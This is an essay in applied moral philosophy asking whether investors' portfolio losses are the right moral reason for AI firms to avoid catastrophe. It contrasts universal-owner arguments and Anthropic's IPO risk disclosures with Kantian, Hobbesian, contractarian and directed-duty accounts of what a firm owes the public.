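# Whether harm to investors is the right moral reason for AI firms to avoid catastrophe

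## The argument that catastrophe is bad for investors

The investor argument is that a company developing artificial intelligence should avoid causing a catastrophe because a catastrophe would harm its investors. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of a whole society or more, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, an attack that takes down power and payment systems together, or AI systems that act against their makers' intentions and that nobody can stop. Economists and lawyers developed the reasoning for other dangers, especially climate change. It reached a wider audience in debates about AI in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public.

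The main alternative to the investor argument is that AI firms have a duty to the public, owed directly to everyone their conduct endangers, whether or not those people hold shares. The two positions often support the same conduct, so the difference may matter little to someone who cares only about the outcome. But they differ on why causing a catastrophe would be wrong, and therefore on whose losses a firm has to weigh.

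### Shareholders, trustees and universal owners

A shareholder owns part of a company, with a claim on its profits and usually a vote on who sits on its board. Shareholders seldom run the company themselves. Directors and managers run it, and they have a fiduciary duty, which is the duty of someone who handles other people's money or affairs to act loyally for those people. Pension fund trustees have the same kind of duty. A teacher with a pension may therefore rely on a long chain in which trustees act for the teacher, an asset manager such as BlackRock acts for the trustees, and the managers of several thousand companies act, in theory, for their shareholders.

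Diversification means spreading money across many holdings so that the failure of one does little damage to the whole. It protects against misfortunes that strike a single company, such as a fraud or a failed product, but not against those that strike the entire economy, because then all the holdings lose value at once.

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it. If a factory pollutes a river and ruins the fishery downstream, neither the factory nor its customers pay for the lost fish, but an investor who owns both the factory and the fishery does. A universal owner is in that investor's position on the largest scale, because it is so big and diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one firm. Large pension funds and government-owned investment funds, called sovereign wealth funds, are the usual examples.

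### The premises

With those terms in hand, the argument is short.

1. Diversified investors bear losses that spread across the whole economy.
2. An AI catastrophe would cause such losses.
3. The managers of a firm should serve its investors.
4. So the managers of an AI firm should avoid the catastrophe.

The claims about diversified investors and about catastrophe are factual and, in outline, hard to deny. A fund that owns a piece of almost every listed company loses money when almost all of them do, and an event that killed or impoverished a large part of the population would hurt most of them. The claim that managers should serve investors is about what managers ought to do, and the "should" in the conclusion can be no stronger than the "should" in this premise. If the premise means only that managers who displease investors lose their jobs, the conclusion is advice on keeping a job. If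 it states a legal duty, the conclusion is a legal one. The conclusion is moral only if the premise means that managers have a moral duty to serve investors.

The short form also omits the assumption that avoiding the catastrophe costs investors less than it saves them. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon 2019), a law article on climate change, says that a diversified owner has reason to curb an externality when the owner's share of the cost is smaller than the owner's share of the benefit to the whole portfolio. Let C be the net amount by which caution lowers the AI firm's market value, and B the expected damage that all other companies avoid as a result. An investor who owns a fraction *a* of the AI firm and a fraction *b* of all the other companies gains when *b*B > *a*C.

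For a founder whose wealth is almost all in the AI firm, *b* is close to zero, and caution that costs the firm anything will rarely pay. An index fund, which holds every company in a market in proportion to its size, owns about the same fraction of each, so *a* and *b* cancel and the condition becomes B > C. Suppose the AI firm makes up 5 per cent of the fund's portfolio and caution would cost the firm a fifth of its value, so that the fund loses 1 per cent. If a catastrophe would halve the value of the fund's other holdings, caution pays for itself once it lowers the chance of catastrophe by a little over two percentage points. The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument appeals to people who worry about AI. An investor who cares about no one else could rationally accept a large loss on an AI company in exchange for a modest gain in safety.

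The sum includes only market values. B is the damage that other companies avoid, so a harm that doesn't lower any company's value adds nothing to B.

### From pension funds to catastrophic risk

James Hawley and Andrew Williams set out the standard version of universal ownership in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They observed that American pension funds and similar institutions had come to own so much of the stock market, and to hold it for so long, that they could not escape a badly run economy by selling. If one company in the portfolio saved money by polluting, other companies in the same portfolio would end up paying for it. They argued that such an owner therefore has a financial reason to take an interest in matters usually left to governments.

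Condon used the idea to explain why large funds were pressing oil companies to emit less, apparently at those companies' expense. By 2019, 360 institutions with a combined $34 trillion had joined Climate Action 100+, a pledge to push companies towards long-term emissions targets. This pressure was puzzling because theorists of corporate law generally assume that shareholders want each company to be worth as much as possible, and that widely diversified investors pay little attention to how any one company behaves. Condon argues that the funds were protecting their other investments.

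Condon imagines BlackRock forcing Chevron and Exxon each to cut emissions by 40 per cent. If each company's share price fell by 20 per cent as a result, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two holdings. To estimate the gain, Condon used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, to compare business as usual with a path that removes 1 per cent of industrial emissions each year until 2100. She added up the difference in damage over a hundred years and converted it to today's value using a discount rate of 7 per cent a year. By this estimate, BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of damage, so the intervention would leave it $3.4 billion better off.

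Condon calls this an oversimplification, since a full answer would have to model how supply and demand respond when an investor targets particular firms. If Exxon pumps less oil, another producer may pump more. Similarly, if a cautious AI firm declines to build a system, a rival may build it. Unlike a single company, a universal owner can partly address this problem, because it holds shares in many of the rivals and can press them all at once. It has no such influence over private companies whose shares it does not own, or over state laboratories.

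Condon acknowledges that the argument also has a legal problem, since directors owe their fiduciary duty to their own company. A pension fund may have excellent reasons to want Exxon to lose money for the sake of the fund's other holdings, but it isn't obvious that Exxon's directors may act on them. In her account, investors get round this by offering a rationale specific to the company, such as that it is ill prepared for future regulation, and she finds several of these rationales unconvincing. "Managers should serve investors" could therefore mean serving them as holders of this company's stock, which is roughly managers' legal duty, or as owners of stock across the whole economy, which is the sense the argument depends on.

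Quigley (2019), in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, extends the theory to catastrophic risk. She asks universal owners to consider fat tails, meaning extreme outcomes that are rare but much likelier than a bell curve would suggest, and bad enough to outweigh years of ordinary returns. She also distinguishes the owners, such as pension funds and university endowments, from the asset managers they hire, whom she calls universal managers. She argues that the managers' incentives discourage them from dealing with climate change and other catastrophic risks, so the owners finance conduct that damages their own long-term interests. If she is right, a teacher's interest in avoiding catastrophe, as a member of a pension fund, may not put any pressure on company boards.

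Quigley's main example is climate change. Applying the reasoning to AI means replacing the oil company with a model developer. Much of the argument still holds, but the calculations are much less reliable. Condon could use a damage model that economists had been refining for decades, whereas there is no agreed figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe or for how far asset prices would fall if one occurred.

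### Existential risk in a share prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the statement's 335 pages cover "risk factors", meaning things that could hurt an investment in the shares. The same section in SpaceX's filing took up 38 pages.

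The sentence in Anthropic's filing that drew headlines is more guarded than the headlines were. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it at length. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, but it gives no probability. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies, objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

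Other passages tie safety directly to the business. In one that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic writes that if models develop faster than safety measures, the result could be safety incidents, government intervention or damage to its reputation, any of which could hurt the company. Anthropic also counts a serious incident at another developer as a risk to itself, even if its own models did no harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points to the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover, which means investors may have to bear the risk themselves.

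It would be unfair to read these risk factors as ethics, although treating the end of humanity as a threat to revenue would be grotesque if they were. As Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, every company that goes public has to set out risks for its investors. A risk factor has to concern the value of the shares because it exists to inform people who may buy them. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) notes that the law secured a warning for those buyers, who went on to pay $81.3 billion for the stock, while nobody consulted the people who would share the danger without owning any. That is a fair complaint about what securities law covers, but weak evidence about what Anthropic's managers think matters.

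The front page of the same document, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes duties that extend beyond investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such companies to consider more than profit. The company accepts that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The second item matters most for the moral question because it covers people outside the company, regardless of what they own. Anthropic's page for prospective buyers likewise describes the company as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. A stated mission does not prove that a firm will act on it, and Mills reports an acknowledged tension: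 Anthropic's success depends on having the most capable models, but their abilities may advance faster than the measures meant to keep them safe.

### Savers, "the public" and the large funds

Critics of the share sale, who had more freedom to choose their words, also spoke about investors. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 October. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, written for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Warren asked whether the company's safety controls match the abilities of its models and how raising money on the stock market would affect the risks. She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel, and about how much of its revenue growth comes from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She set a deadline of 3 November.

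Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) expressed Warren's concern in the phrase "Americans Holding the Bag", which means being left with losses that others have escaped. Her concern linked the safety of the models to the safety of people's money. That link had a practical basis, since Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering setting aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual buyers. By the time the shares began trading in November, Warren and other critics were calling the sale a danger to the global financial system, as Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) reported.

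Her questions about safety controls would make just as much sense if nobody's savings were at stake. A second letter, which reached Amodei the same day, dealt with safety as a matter of industry policy and had nothing to do with the share sale, according to 杨's report. In it, three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, asked five companies, including Anthropic, to disclose any incident in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards. They also wanted notice of future incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if critical infrastructure was involved.

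A week later, Tech Policy Press published Scherer's (2026) *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, in which he argues that Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it can count on earning. He compares its $96 billion in cash with at least $582 billion in non-cancellable commitments to five suppliers and about $895 billion in commitments overall. If revenue falls short, he writes, "workers, retail investors, and retirees" will bear the losses. The public in his title therefore consists largely of people exposed to Anthropic through a brokerage account or a retirement plan. That focus suits an appeal to the SEC, because protecting investors is a central part of its job, and Scherer fears a financial collapse rather than a catastrophe caused by AI systems. But applying his use of "the public" to catastrophic risk would leave out everyone without savings.

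In the AI debate, the argument closest to Condon's comes from Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI development. They want builders, funders, regulators and users of advanced AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They expressly do not ask anyone to slow down.

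In their appeal to large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these funds are exposed twice, because they invest in AI developers and also in nearly every large company that now uses AI to decide on credit, hiring or medical diagnosis. An AI system can repeat a bad decision a million times before anyone notices, and across a whole portfolio, they write, "there is no hedge for that". They offer no calculation like Condon's, so their claim rests on the structure of the funds' holdings rather than an estimate of loss. They add the threat that a trustee who held a risk others had named in public, and failed to price it, will not be able to plead ignorance. They urge funds to put the questions to every company they hold, publish which ones have answered, and vote accordingly.

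Funds would have little influence through voting at Anthropic. The co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. Funds could still sell the stock or refuse to buy it.

### Three jobs for investor interest

People may appeal to investors' losses for any of three purposes, and an appeal that succeeds at one may fail at another.

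Investor interest can motivate a firm in practice if investors see the danger, want it reduced, and can make managers listen. Condon's evidence from climate campaigns is mildly encouraging. Of 20 shareholder proposals in 2018 that asked companies to analyse their prospects if warming is limited to two degrees, investors withdrew 12 before a vote because the board had conceded. Rosenbacke and colleagues also appeal to investor interest as a motive. They consider what leverage each of several groups has, including investors, governments, hospitals and the AI laboratories themselves.

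The argument can also justify a firm's conduct in law. Directors who give up profit may have to explain themselves to shareholders, and company law readily accepts "this protects the value of your investment" as a reason. This reason fits best when the loss would fall on the company's own stock. Directors who cite losses to the shareholders' other holdings face the gap that Condon describes. A public benefit corporation needs this reason less, because it may cite the people its conduct affects.

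Harm to investors is the moral reason to avoid catastrophe only if it is the whole or main reason that causing one is wrong. None of the writers above asserts that. Condon comes close to disowning it, since she describes the funds' aims as profit-seeking and "unrelated to any personal moral agenda". Yet when someone urges an AI firm to hold back and mentions only the losses of shareholders and savers, a listener may reasonably conclude that those are the losses that count. The funds can influence boards, and the law will accept their losses as an explanation, but neither fact shows whether those losses are the right moral reason.

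## Prudential reasons, duties to investors and moral reasons

A prudential reason for someone to act rests on that person's own interests. A cyclist who wants to ride home has a prudential reason to lock her bicycle. A moral reason rests on what someone owes to other people, or on what is good for them, and it holds whether or not acting on it benefits the person who acts. Someone who finds a wallet has a moral reason to return it, even if it is full of cash and nobody saw her pick it up.

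Whether a financial loss is a prudential or a moral reason to act depends on who has to decide what to do about it. If a pension fund is about to lose half its value, a teacher who depends on it has a prudential reason to want someone to prevent the loss. A trustee with no money in the fund has no prudential reason, but he has a moral one because the teacher has entrusted her savings to him.

Prudential and moral reasons often support the same act, which makes them easy to confuse. Kant separates them in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) with the example of a man in difficulty who is tempted to make a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The man can ask whether the lie would be prudent. It would get him out of trouble now, but if people found out, losing their trust might hurt him more than the trouble would have, so he may decide that honesty is the safer policy. He can also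 ask whether the lie would be right. Kant thinks he can answer this without predicting what would happen if he lied, by asking whether he could want everyone in difficulty to make false promises. He couldn't, because nobody would then believe a promise, including his. Both questions lead to honesty here, but Kant points out that deserting the prudent policy "can sometimes be very advantageous", whereas deserting the duty is always wrong.

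### A moral duty to protect someone else's interests

An investor who wants an AI firm to avoid catastrophe because she would lose money has a prudential reason. The firm's managers need a different reason, since the money isn't theirs. Many managers also own shares, but the investor argument should apply just as well to a manager who owns none. It connects the investor's loss to his decision through the premise that managers should serve investors. If that "should" is a moral one, the argument is a hybrid, in which the manager has a moral duty to protect the investor's prudential interest.

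Managers plausibly do have such a duty. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, Prichard (1912) observes that obligations rest on different relations between people. The obligation to pay a bill depends on our having asked for goods, received them, and said or implied that we would pay. Managers stand in much the same relation to investors, whose money they took on the understanding that they would look after it. But Prichard thinks the obligation not to hurt another person's feelings needs no such history, only that both of us are human beings living in the same world. If so, that relation should also be enough to oblige us not to kill a stranger.

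It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the investor argument as mere greed. A manager who gives up a bonus to protect a retired teacher's savings is acting on a respectable moral reason. The duty, however, is owed only to investors. Every link in the chain that leads to the teacher's pension may be a moral duty, but the chain serves only her interests. It doesn't cover a person whom the catastrophe would kill unless he is also an investor.

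Thomas Hobbes described a similar arrangement in the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" in *Leviathan* (1651). A master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, and the servant doesn't do it. The stranger goes without the money, but Hobbes thinks the servant has injured only the master, whom he had agreed to obey. The servant had no agreement with the stranger "and therefore could not injure him". By "injury" Hobbes means roughly what philosophers now call wronging, which is violating a duty owed to a particular person, as distinct from harming, which is making someone worse off.

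Under the investor argument, the public is in the same position as Hobbes's stranger. If an AI firm caused a catastrophe, its managers would have wronged their investors, while everyone else would have suffered damage without being wronged. Hobbes's verdict is easier to accept in the servant's case, because the stranger only misses out on a gift, whereas people who die in a catastrophe lose something they already had.

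### A halted training run

Suppose a laboratory is training a new AI model when tests show that the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The board halts the training. It might do so because a catastrophe would damage its investors' portfolios, because the laboratory would wrong the people it had put in danger, or for both reasons. The board does the same thing whichever reason it has, so the difference between the reasons shows only when something else about the case changes.

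Suppose that just before the board meets, a large index fund sells its controlling stake to a founder who has little to lose outside the laboratory and wants to press on. If the board was going to halt for its investors' sake, it has now lost its reason, and its duty to serve the new owner even gives it a reason to continue. But the weapon would be just as deadly as before, so the sale is irrelevant to a board that was going to halt for the public's sake.

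Kant calls right action that rests on a non-moral ground "contingent and precarious", because the same ground will sometimes produce the right act but more often the wrong one. "More often" seems too pessimistic about prudence, and he gives no evidence for it. His remark also needs adjusting here, because the manager's ground is moral. A moral reason holds whether or not acting on it benefits the person who acts, and the manager's duty to investors meets that condition, since it requires him to halt even if he loses his bonus. But it would stop requiring this if halting no longer served the investors' interests, so it protects everyone else unreliably even though it is a real duty.

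A duty to the public can also lapse. If the engineers found a way to make the model harmless, the board could permissibly restart the run. But the duty would then have lapsed because the danger was gone, not because someone had sold shares.

A second change concerns the size of the losses. Suppose halting would cost investors $2 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would kill 200,000 people and take $500 billion off investors' portfolios. Halting would then save investors an expected $5 billion, more than it costs them. If the laboratory's analysts cut their estimate of the market damage to $100 billion, perhaps because they expect factories to reopen sooner, the expected saving falls to $1 billion, and a board that counts only investors' losses restarts the run. Halting would prevent an expected 2,000 deaths on either estimate. If the analysts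 had instead doubled their estimate of the deaths and left the market damage unchanged, that board would have had no more reason to halt than before.

If a board halts a training run because of what it owes the public, the strength of its reason depends on what would happen to the people in danger, though moral theories disagree about how. Someone who adds up harms will say that twice as many deaths make the reason twice as strong, while someone who thinks in terms of rights may say that far fewer deaths would already be decisive. Neither would treat an earlier reopening of the factories as a reason to restart the run.

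Finally, suppose the laboratory tells every shareholder what its tests found, and they all vote to carry on. Hobbes holds that whatever someone does to a man in accordance with the man's own declared will "is no injury to him". On that principle, the managers no longer wrong the shareholders by risking their money, so they no longer have a duty to halt for the shareholders' sake. The vote has to be unanimous because a majority can't release the managers from what they owe to the minority. But the shareholders can't release the laboratory from what it owes to anyone else. Only the people in danger could do that, and nobody has asked them. Even Hobbes, who traces all injustice to broken agreements, thinks private men may forgive one another's debts but not robbery or violence, because he thinks these also injure the commonwealth.

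A board might halt both to protect investors and to protect the public. If each reason would have been enough on its own, the halt survives a change of owners, a revised estimate of market damage or a shareholder vote, and mentioning the investors does no harm. If the board halts only because the two reasons together outweigh the reasons against halting, any of those changes could reverse the decision. Anthropic's legal duty to "balance" the interests of stockholders and the people it affects sounds more like the second case. Under such a rule, the public's safety depends on how much weight the directors give it.

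A person who sincerely believed that a firm owes nothing to anyone except its investors could accept all of these results, which follow from that belief. But few people who appeal to investors' losses would want to defend restarting the run because the shares had changed hands.

### The shopkeeper and moral credit

Kant's best-known example of acting rightly for a self-interested reason is a merchant who doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers. Where there is plenty of business, a sensible merchant keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anybody else. His customers get honest service, but Kant says this is no ground for believing that he acted from duty, since "his advantage required it". Nor can we assume that he treated them equally out of affection. He did what duty requires, but he did it out of self-interest, so for Kant the act has no moral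 worth.

Velleman illustrates the contrast with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One wants to attract more customers. The other would prefer to shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the reluctant one's act has moral worth, a claim that Velleman counts among the most puzzling in the book. Kant even says that someone who helps others because he enjoys making them happy deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem, because he too is following an inclination. Many readers find that perverse, but one can reject it and still accept the simpler point about the merchant, that doing the right thing is different from deserving moral credit for it. Hobbes drew much the same distinction more than a century earlier. He writes that a man who avoids unjust acts out of fear is not thereby just, because his will is framed "by the apparent benefit of what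 he is to do", and that his just actions can make him at most "guiltless".

The manager who halts the training run for his investors is less like the self-interested merchant than like an assistant in the merchant's shop. The assistant charges the child a fair price because she promised the owner to run the shop profitably, and fair prices are good for business. She isn't acting for her own advantage, and she deserves credit for keeping her promise, but not for honesty towards the child, since she would have overcharged him if the owner's profits had required it. Similarly, the manager deserves credit for looking after other people's money faithfully, but not for concern for the people whom the weapon would have killed.

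Whether the laboratory itself could deserve credit is less clear. For Kant, the worth of an act lies in its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, and in the person's respect for the moral law, which he calls a feeling produced by reason. A company has no such feeling. Four of its nine directors might vote to halt for the investors' sake, three for the public's, and two because they always vote with the chair. Each director may or may not deserve credit, but the company has no motive of its own beyond theirs.

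A company can, however, have something close to a maxim. If a laboratory has committed itself to halt whenever a model fails a certain test, whatever happens to the share price, and has kept to that rule when doing so lost it money, it can reasonably be described as acting on that principle. It needs only a settled way of making decisions, not a conscience. The evidence that it acts on the principle has to come from occasions when safety and profit conflict, because a laboratory that halts when halting also suits its investors shows as little about its principles as the merchant does by keeping a fixed price.

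None of this makes the halt any less right. Prichard says that if we pay our bills from fear of the county court, "we shall still have done what we ought", though not as we ought. He thinks an act's rightness has nothing to do with its motive, and John Stuart Mill held a similar view. So if the only question is whether the laboratory should halt, we can't fault the investor argument over how much credit the laboratory deserves. If harm to investors is the wrong moral reason, that must be because the argument gives a false account of why halting is required.

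### An answer to a different question

Prichard offers a general argument that appeals to self-interest give such a false account. He starts from a familiar experience. Someone who has always accepted that she ought to keep her promises finds that doing so is tiresome and requires sacrifice, and asks whether she really ought to. Philosophers have often tried to reassure her by showing that she will be happier if she keeps them, and Prichard finds versions of this reply in Plato, Butler and Mill, among others.

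Suppose the reply convinces her that breaking her promise would make her miserable. She wants to be happy, so she is no longer reluctant to keep it. But she had asked whether she ought to keep the promise even at a loss to herself, and the reply doesn't answer that. He says the reply "only makes us want to keep" our engagements.

Suppose an investor asks why the laboratory ought not to endanger millions of people, and someone tells her that her portfolio would suffer. She now has a motive for opposing the run, but she has not learned what is wrong with it. A manager who hears that his investors would suffer does learn of something he ought to do, because he has a duty to protect them. But if he asked why he ought not to endanger the people who might die, he has learned only that he owes it to his investors to halt the run.

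Prichard argues in a footnote that if the badness of pain were the reason we ought not to inflict it on others, it would equally be a reason not to inflict it on ourselves. Yet we would call a person who hurt himself for no purpose foolish, not wrong. Similarly, an investor who stakes her own savings on a reckless training run may be foolish, but what the laboratory does to people who never invested is a moral matter.

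Prichard himself thinks that some obligations need no proof. It is reasonable to ask "why should I?" when the act has been only partly described. Someone told to give X a present, for example, may not know that X once did him a kindness. But once we know all the relevant facts, he thinks, we either see the obligation directly or we don't, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. For the laboratory, the full description would be that continuing might kill a great many people who have not agreed to the risk, and no further reason to stop would be needed.

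This is hard to argue with, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already see it. Prichard's argument assumes a difference between what a person ought to do and what is in her interest. If moral rules just are the rules that self-interested people have reason to accept, that difference disappears, and an answer in terms of interest is the right kind of answer. Philosophers have defended this view of moral rules for centuries.

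### Morality from mutual advantage

Hobbes gives his version in reply to the fool, a character who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The fool accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them is called unjust. But he asks whether breaking one might sometimes be rational, particularly when the prize, such as a kingdom taken by treachery, is so great that the winner need no longer fear other people's power.

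Hobbes answers that breaking an agreement is never rational where the other side has already kept its part, or where some power can enforce the agreement. He argues that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so risking one's own destruction is foolish even if the gamble succeeds. He adds that nobody can survive alone without a common power to keep the peace, so everyone needs allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join or remain in a society only if its members misjudge him, and he can't rely on their mistake. A usurper also can't reasonably expect to gain a kingdom, and if he succeeds, he teaches others to do the same to him.

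Much of this applies to an AI firm, which needs customers, computer chips, electricity and permission to operate. Other people can withhold all of these if they see that the firm would gamble with their lives. But Hobbes's reply depends on the cheat being weak enough to need other people and visible enough for them to catch. It is least convincing in the case the fool cares about most, where success would put the winner beyond everyone else's power. There, Hobbes can only say that such attempts are likely to fail.

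David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most developed modern attempt to derive morality from mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains his argument, which starts with people who take no interest in one another's interests. They gain a great deal from cooperating, but each does best by cheating while the others keep their word. If they all reason that way, they all cheat and end up worse off than if they had all been honest. Gauthier's solution is for them to become people who keep agreements with others of the same disposition. The others then trust them, and they get the benefits of cooperation. Critics doubt that keeping an agreement is rational for a self-interested person once the others have done their part and that person would benefit from cheating.

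He also derives the content of the rules. If a party gets *u* under a proposed agreement, and would get *m* with none of the benefits of cooperation and *M* with all of them, its proportionate gain is (*u* − *m*)/(*M* − *m*). In the 2013 version of his theory, Gauthier says that rational parties will choose the agreement that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Suppose a laboratory could gain at most 10 from cooperating with a government, and the government at most 4. An agreement under which they gain 8 and 0.8 gives the government only a fifth of its possible gain. If they gain 5 and 2 instead, each gets half of its possible gain, and if no available agreement gives both more than half, they should accept this one.

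Gauthier adds that the parties must not start from advantages they gained by making others worse off. He takes this condition from John Locke. It serves a practical purpose in his theory, because people who bargain under coercion are unlikely to keep the agreement.

On both philosophers' accounts of mutual advantage, an AI firm owes restraint to more people than its investors. Workers, customers, voters and neighbouring governments belong in the bargain whether or not they own shares, because they all have something the firm needs or can make trouble for it.

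### People with nothing to offer or withhold

The list still leaves out some of the people whom the weapon could kill, such as a man who has spent decades in a nursing home with severe brain damage. He has no savings and no relatives, and he will never work for the laboratory, buy its products, vote or sue. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes two ways someone can fall outside a bargain of this kind. He may be unable to contribute as much as he needs to take out, or he may be unable to harm the others, so that they gain nothing by restraining themselves towards him. Both apply to the man in the nursing home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory threatens to exclude the severely disabled, the global poor and animals. Peter Vallentyne's summary of Gauthier adds children and future generations.

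Contractarians, who defend this approach, have several replies. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so a person in a coma isn't excluded merely because he can't sign anything. But this doesn't help the man in the nursing home, because the others have no reason to make an agreement with him.

Lawrence Becker argues that self-interested people would agree to an insurance scheme that provides decent care for whoever needs it, because anyone might become disabled. This works well for future risks. But an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people who know they are healthy have no selfish reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue instead that people who depend on others contribute something valuable by trusting them, because cooperation is easier to maintain where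 trust is widespread. This argument may cover many disabled people, but not someone whose injuries leave him unable to trust anyone. Andrew Cohen suggests that a party to the bargain could insist on protection for an outsider, as a man might refuse to deal with a neighbour who won't respect his dog. The outsider's protection then lasts only as long as someone cares about him and has the power to insist.

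The best of the replies is a model by Peter Vanderschraaf, which Eriksson sets out in detail. People meet repeatedly in pairs. In each pair, a provider has produced something that can be shared and decides how much to offer the recipient. An active recipient can refuse the offer and destroy the goods for both, but an inactive recipient can do nothing, so a selfish provider would give him nothing. Chance determines who plays which part in each round. Because everyone is inactive some of the time, they all do better in the long run if providers always hand over half than if they share only with people who can retaliate. The players enforce this rule themselves by treating anyone who has given an innocent partner less than half as guilty. From then on, providers offer him nothing and active recipients refuse whatever he offers.

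So self-interested people can have reason to share with someone who is completely powerless at the time. Eriksson accepts this, but points out that they have this reason because they expect to be in the same position one day. Once they can identify the people who will never be able to contribute, they can exclude them and still insure one another. Vanderschraaf avoids this exclusion by requiring contributions only from those able to make them, but Eriksson argues that the resulting theory is no longer one of mutual advantage.

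Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, is more sympathetic. He thinks the model answers critics who say that such a theory could never protect the vulnerable. It can't guarantee their protection, and he concludes that its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of any theory of justice. He also notes that receiving the benefits of justice is different from being owed them. This matters for the training run, because a pathogen wouldn't spare the man in the nursing home, and a laboratory that halts for the sake of his neighbours saves him too. Under the theory, though, the laboratory owed that protection only to the neighbours, which puts the man in the position of Hobbes's stranger.

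Gauthier was prepared to accept results like this. In a passage that Van Schoelandt quotes, he recommends "trusting theory rather than intuition" and asks what weight a moral intuition can have if morality is to be part of rational choice. His reply is consistent, but it assumes that morality must be part of rational choice, which is the point in dispute. Most people are more certain that a laboratory would wrong a helpless man by killing him than they are of any premise about what self-interested bargainers would accept, so they can reasonably take the case as evidence against the theory.

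## The difference between harming investors and wronging the public

If a laboratory killed the man in the nursing home, it would act wrongly, and it would also wrong him, meaning that the complaint would be his. A directed duty is a duty owed to a particular person, who holds a matching claim. Suppose a woman borrows a friend's van, promises to return it on Friday and keeps it until Monday. The friend can demand the van on Friday night. He can expect an apology and the cost of hiring another van, and he can forgive her, or tell her beforehand that Monday will do. A customer of his whose sofa arrives three days late as a result may lose more than he does, but she has no claim on the borrower and can't forgive her on his behalf.

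R. Jay Wallace argues in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that moral obligations in general are directed, meaning they are owed to particular people, including strangers to whom we have promised nothing. Someone whose claim is flouted suffers a moral injury and has a ground for resentment, while onlookers have grounds only for disapproval. It is harder to say whether people not yet born can hold such claims. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, don't need directed duties and could reject the investor argument simply because it doesn't count most of the deaths. But directed duties also explain why the people in danger are entitled to an answer.

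Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), imagines someone standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him feel sorry that you are in pain. His reason would then be that pain is bad, which is also a reason for anyone else who could relieve yours. Or you might demand that he move. The demand gives him a reason based on your authority over what he does to you, and he has to answer to you if he ignores it. The investor argument gives neither reason. Like telling him that your limp will cost his employer a sale, it appeals to a third party's financial loss.

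Harming someone is different from wronging them, and either can happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old one without wronging its owner. A nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity wrongs him even if he never finds out and nothing comes of it. Similarly, investors in an AI firm lose money when a rival releases a better model, but the firm's managers have not wronged them unless those managers were careless, disloyal or dishonest.

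Courts have had to draw this distinction too. In 1924 a railway guard in New York pushed a man to help him onto a moving train. The man dropped a parcel of fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. The state's highest court rejected her claim in 1928. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that she had to show a wrong to herself, and could not sue "as the vicarious beneficiary of a breach of duty to another". Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably.

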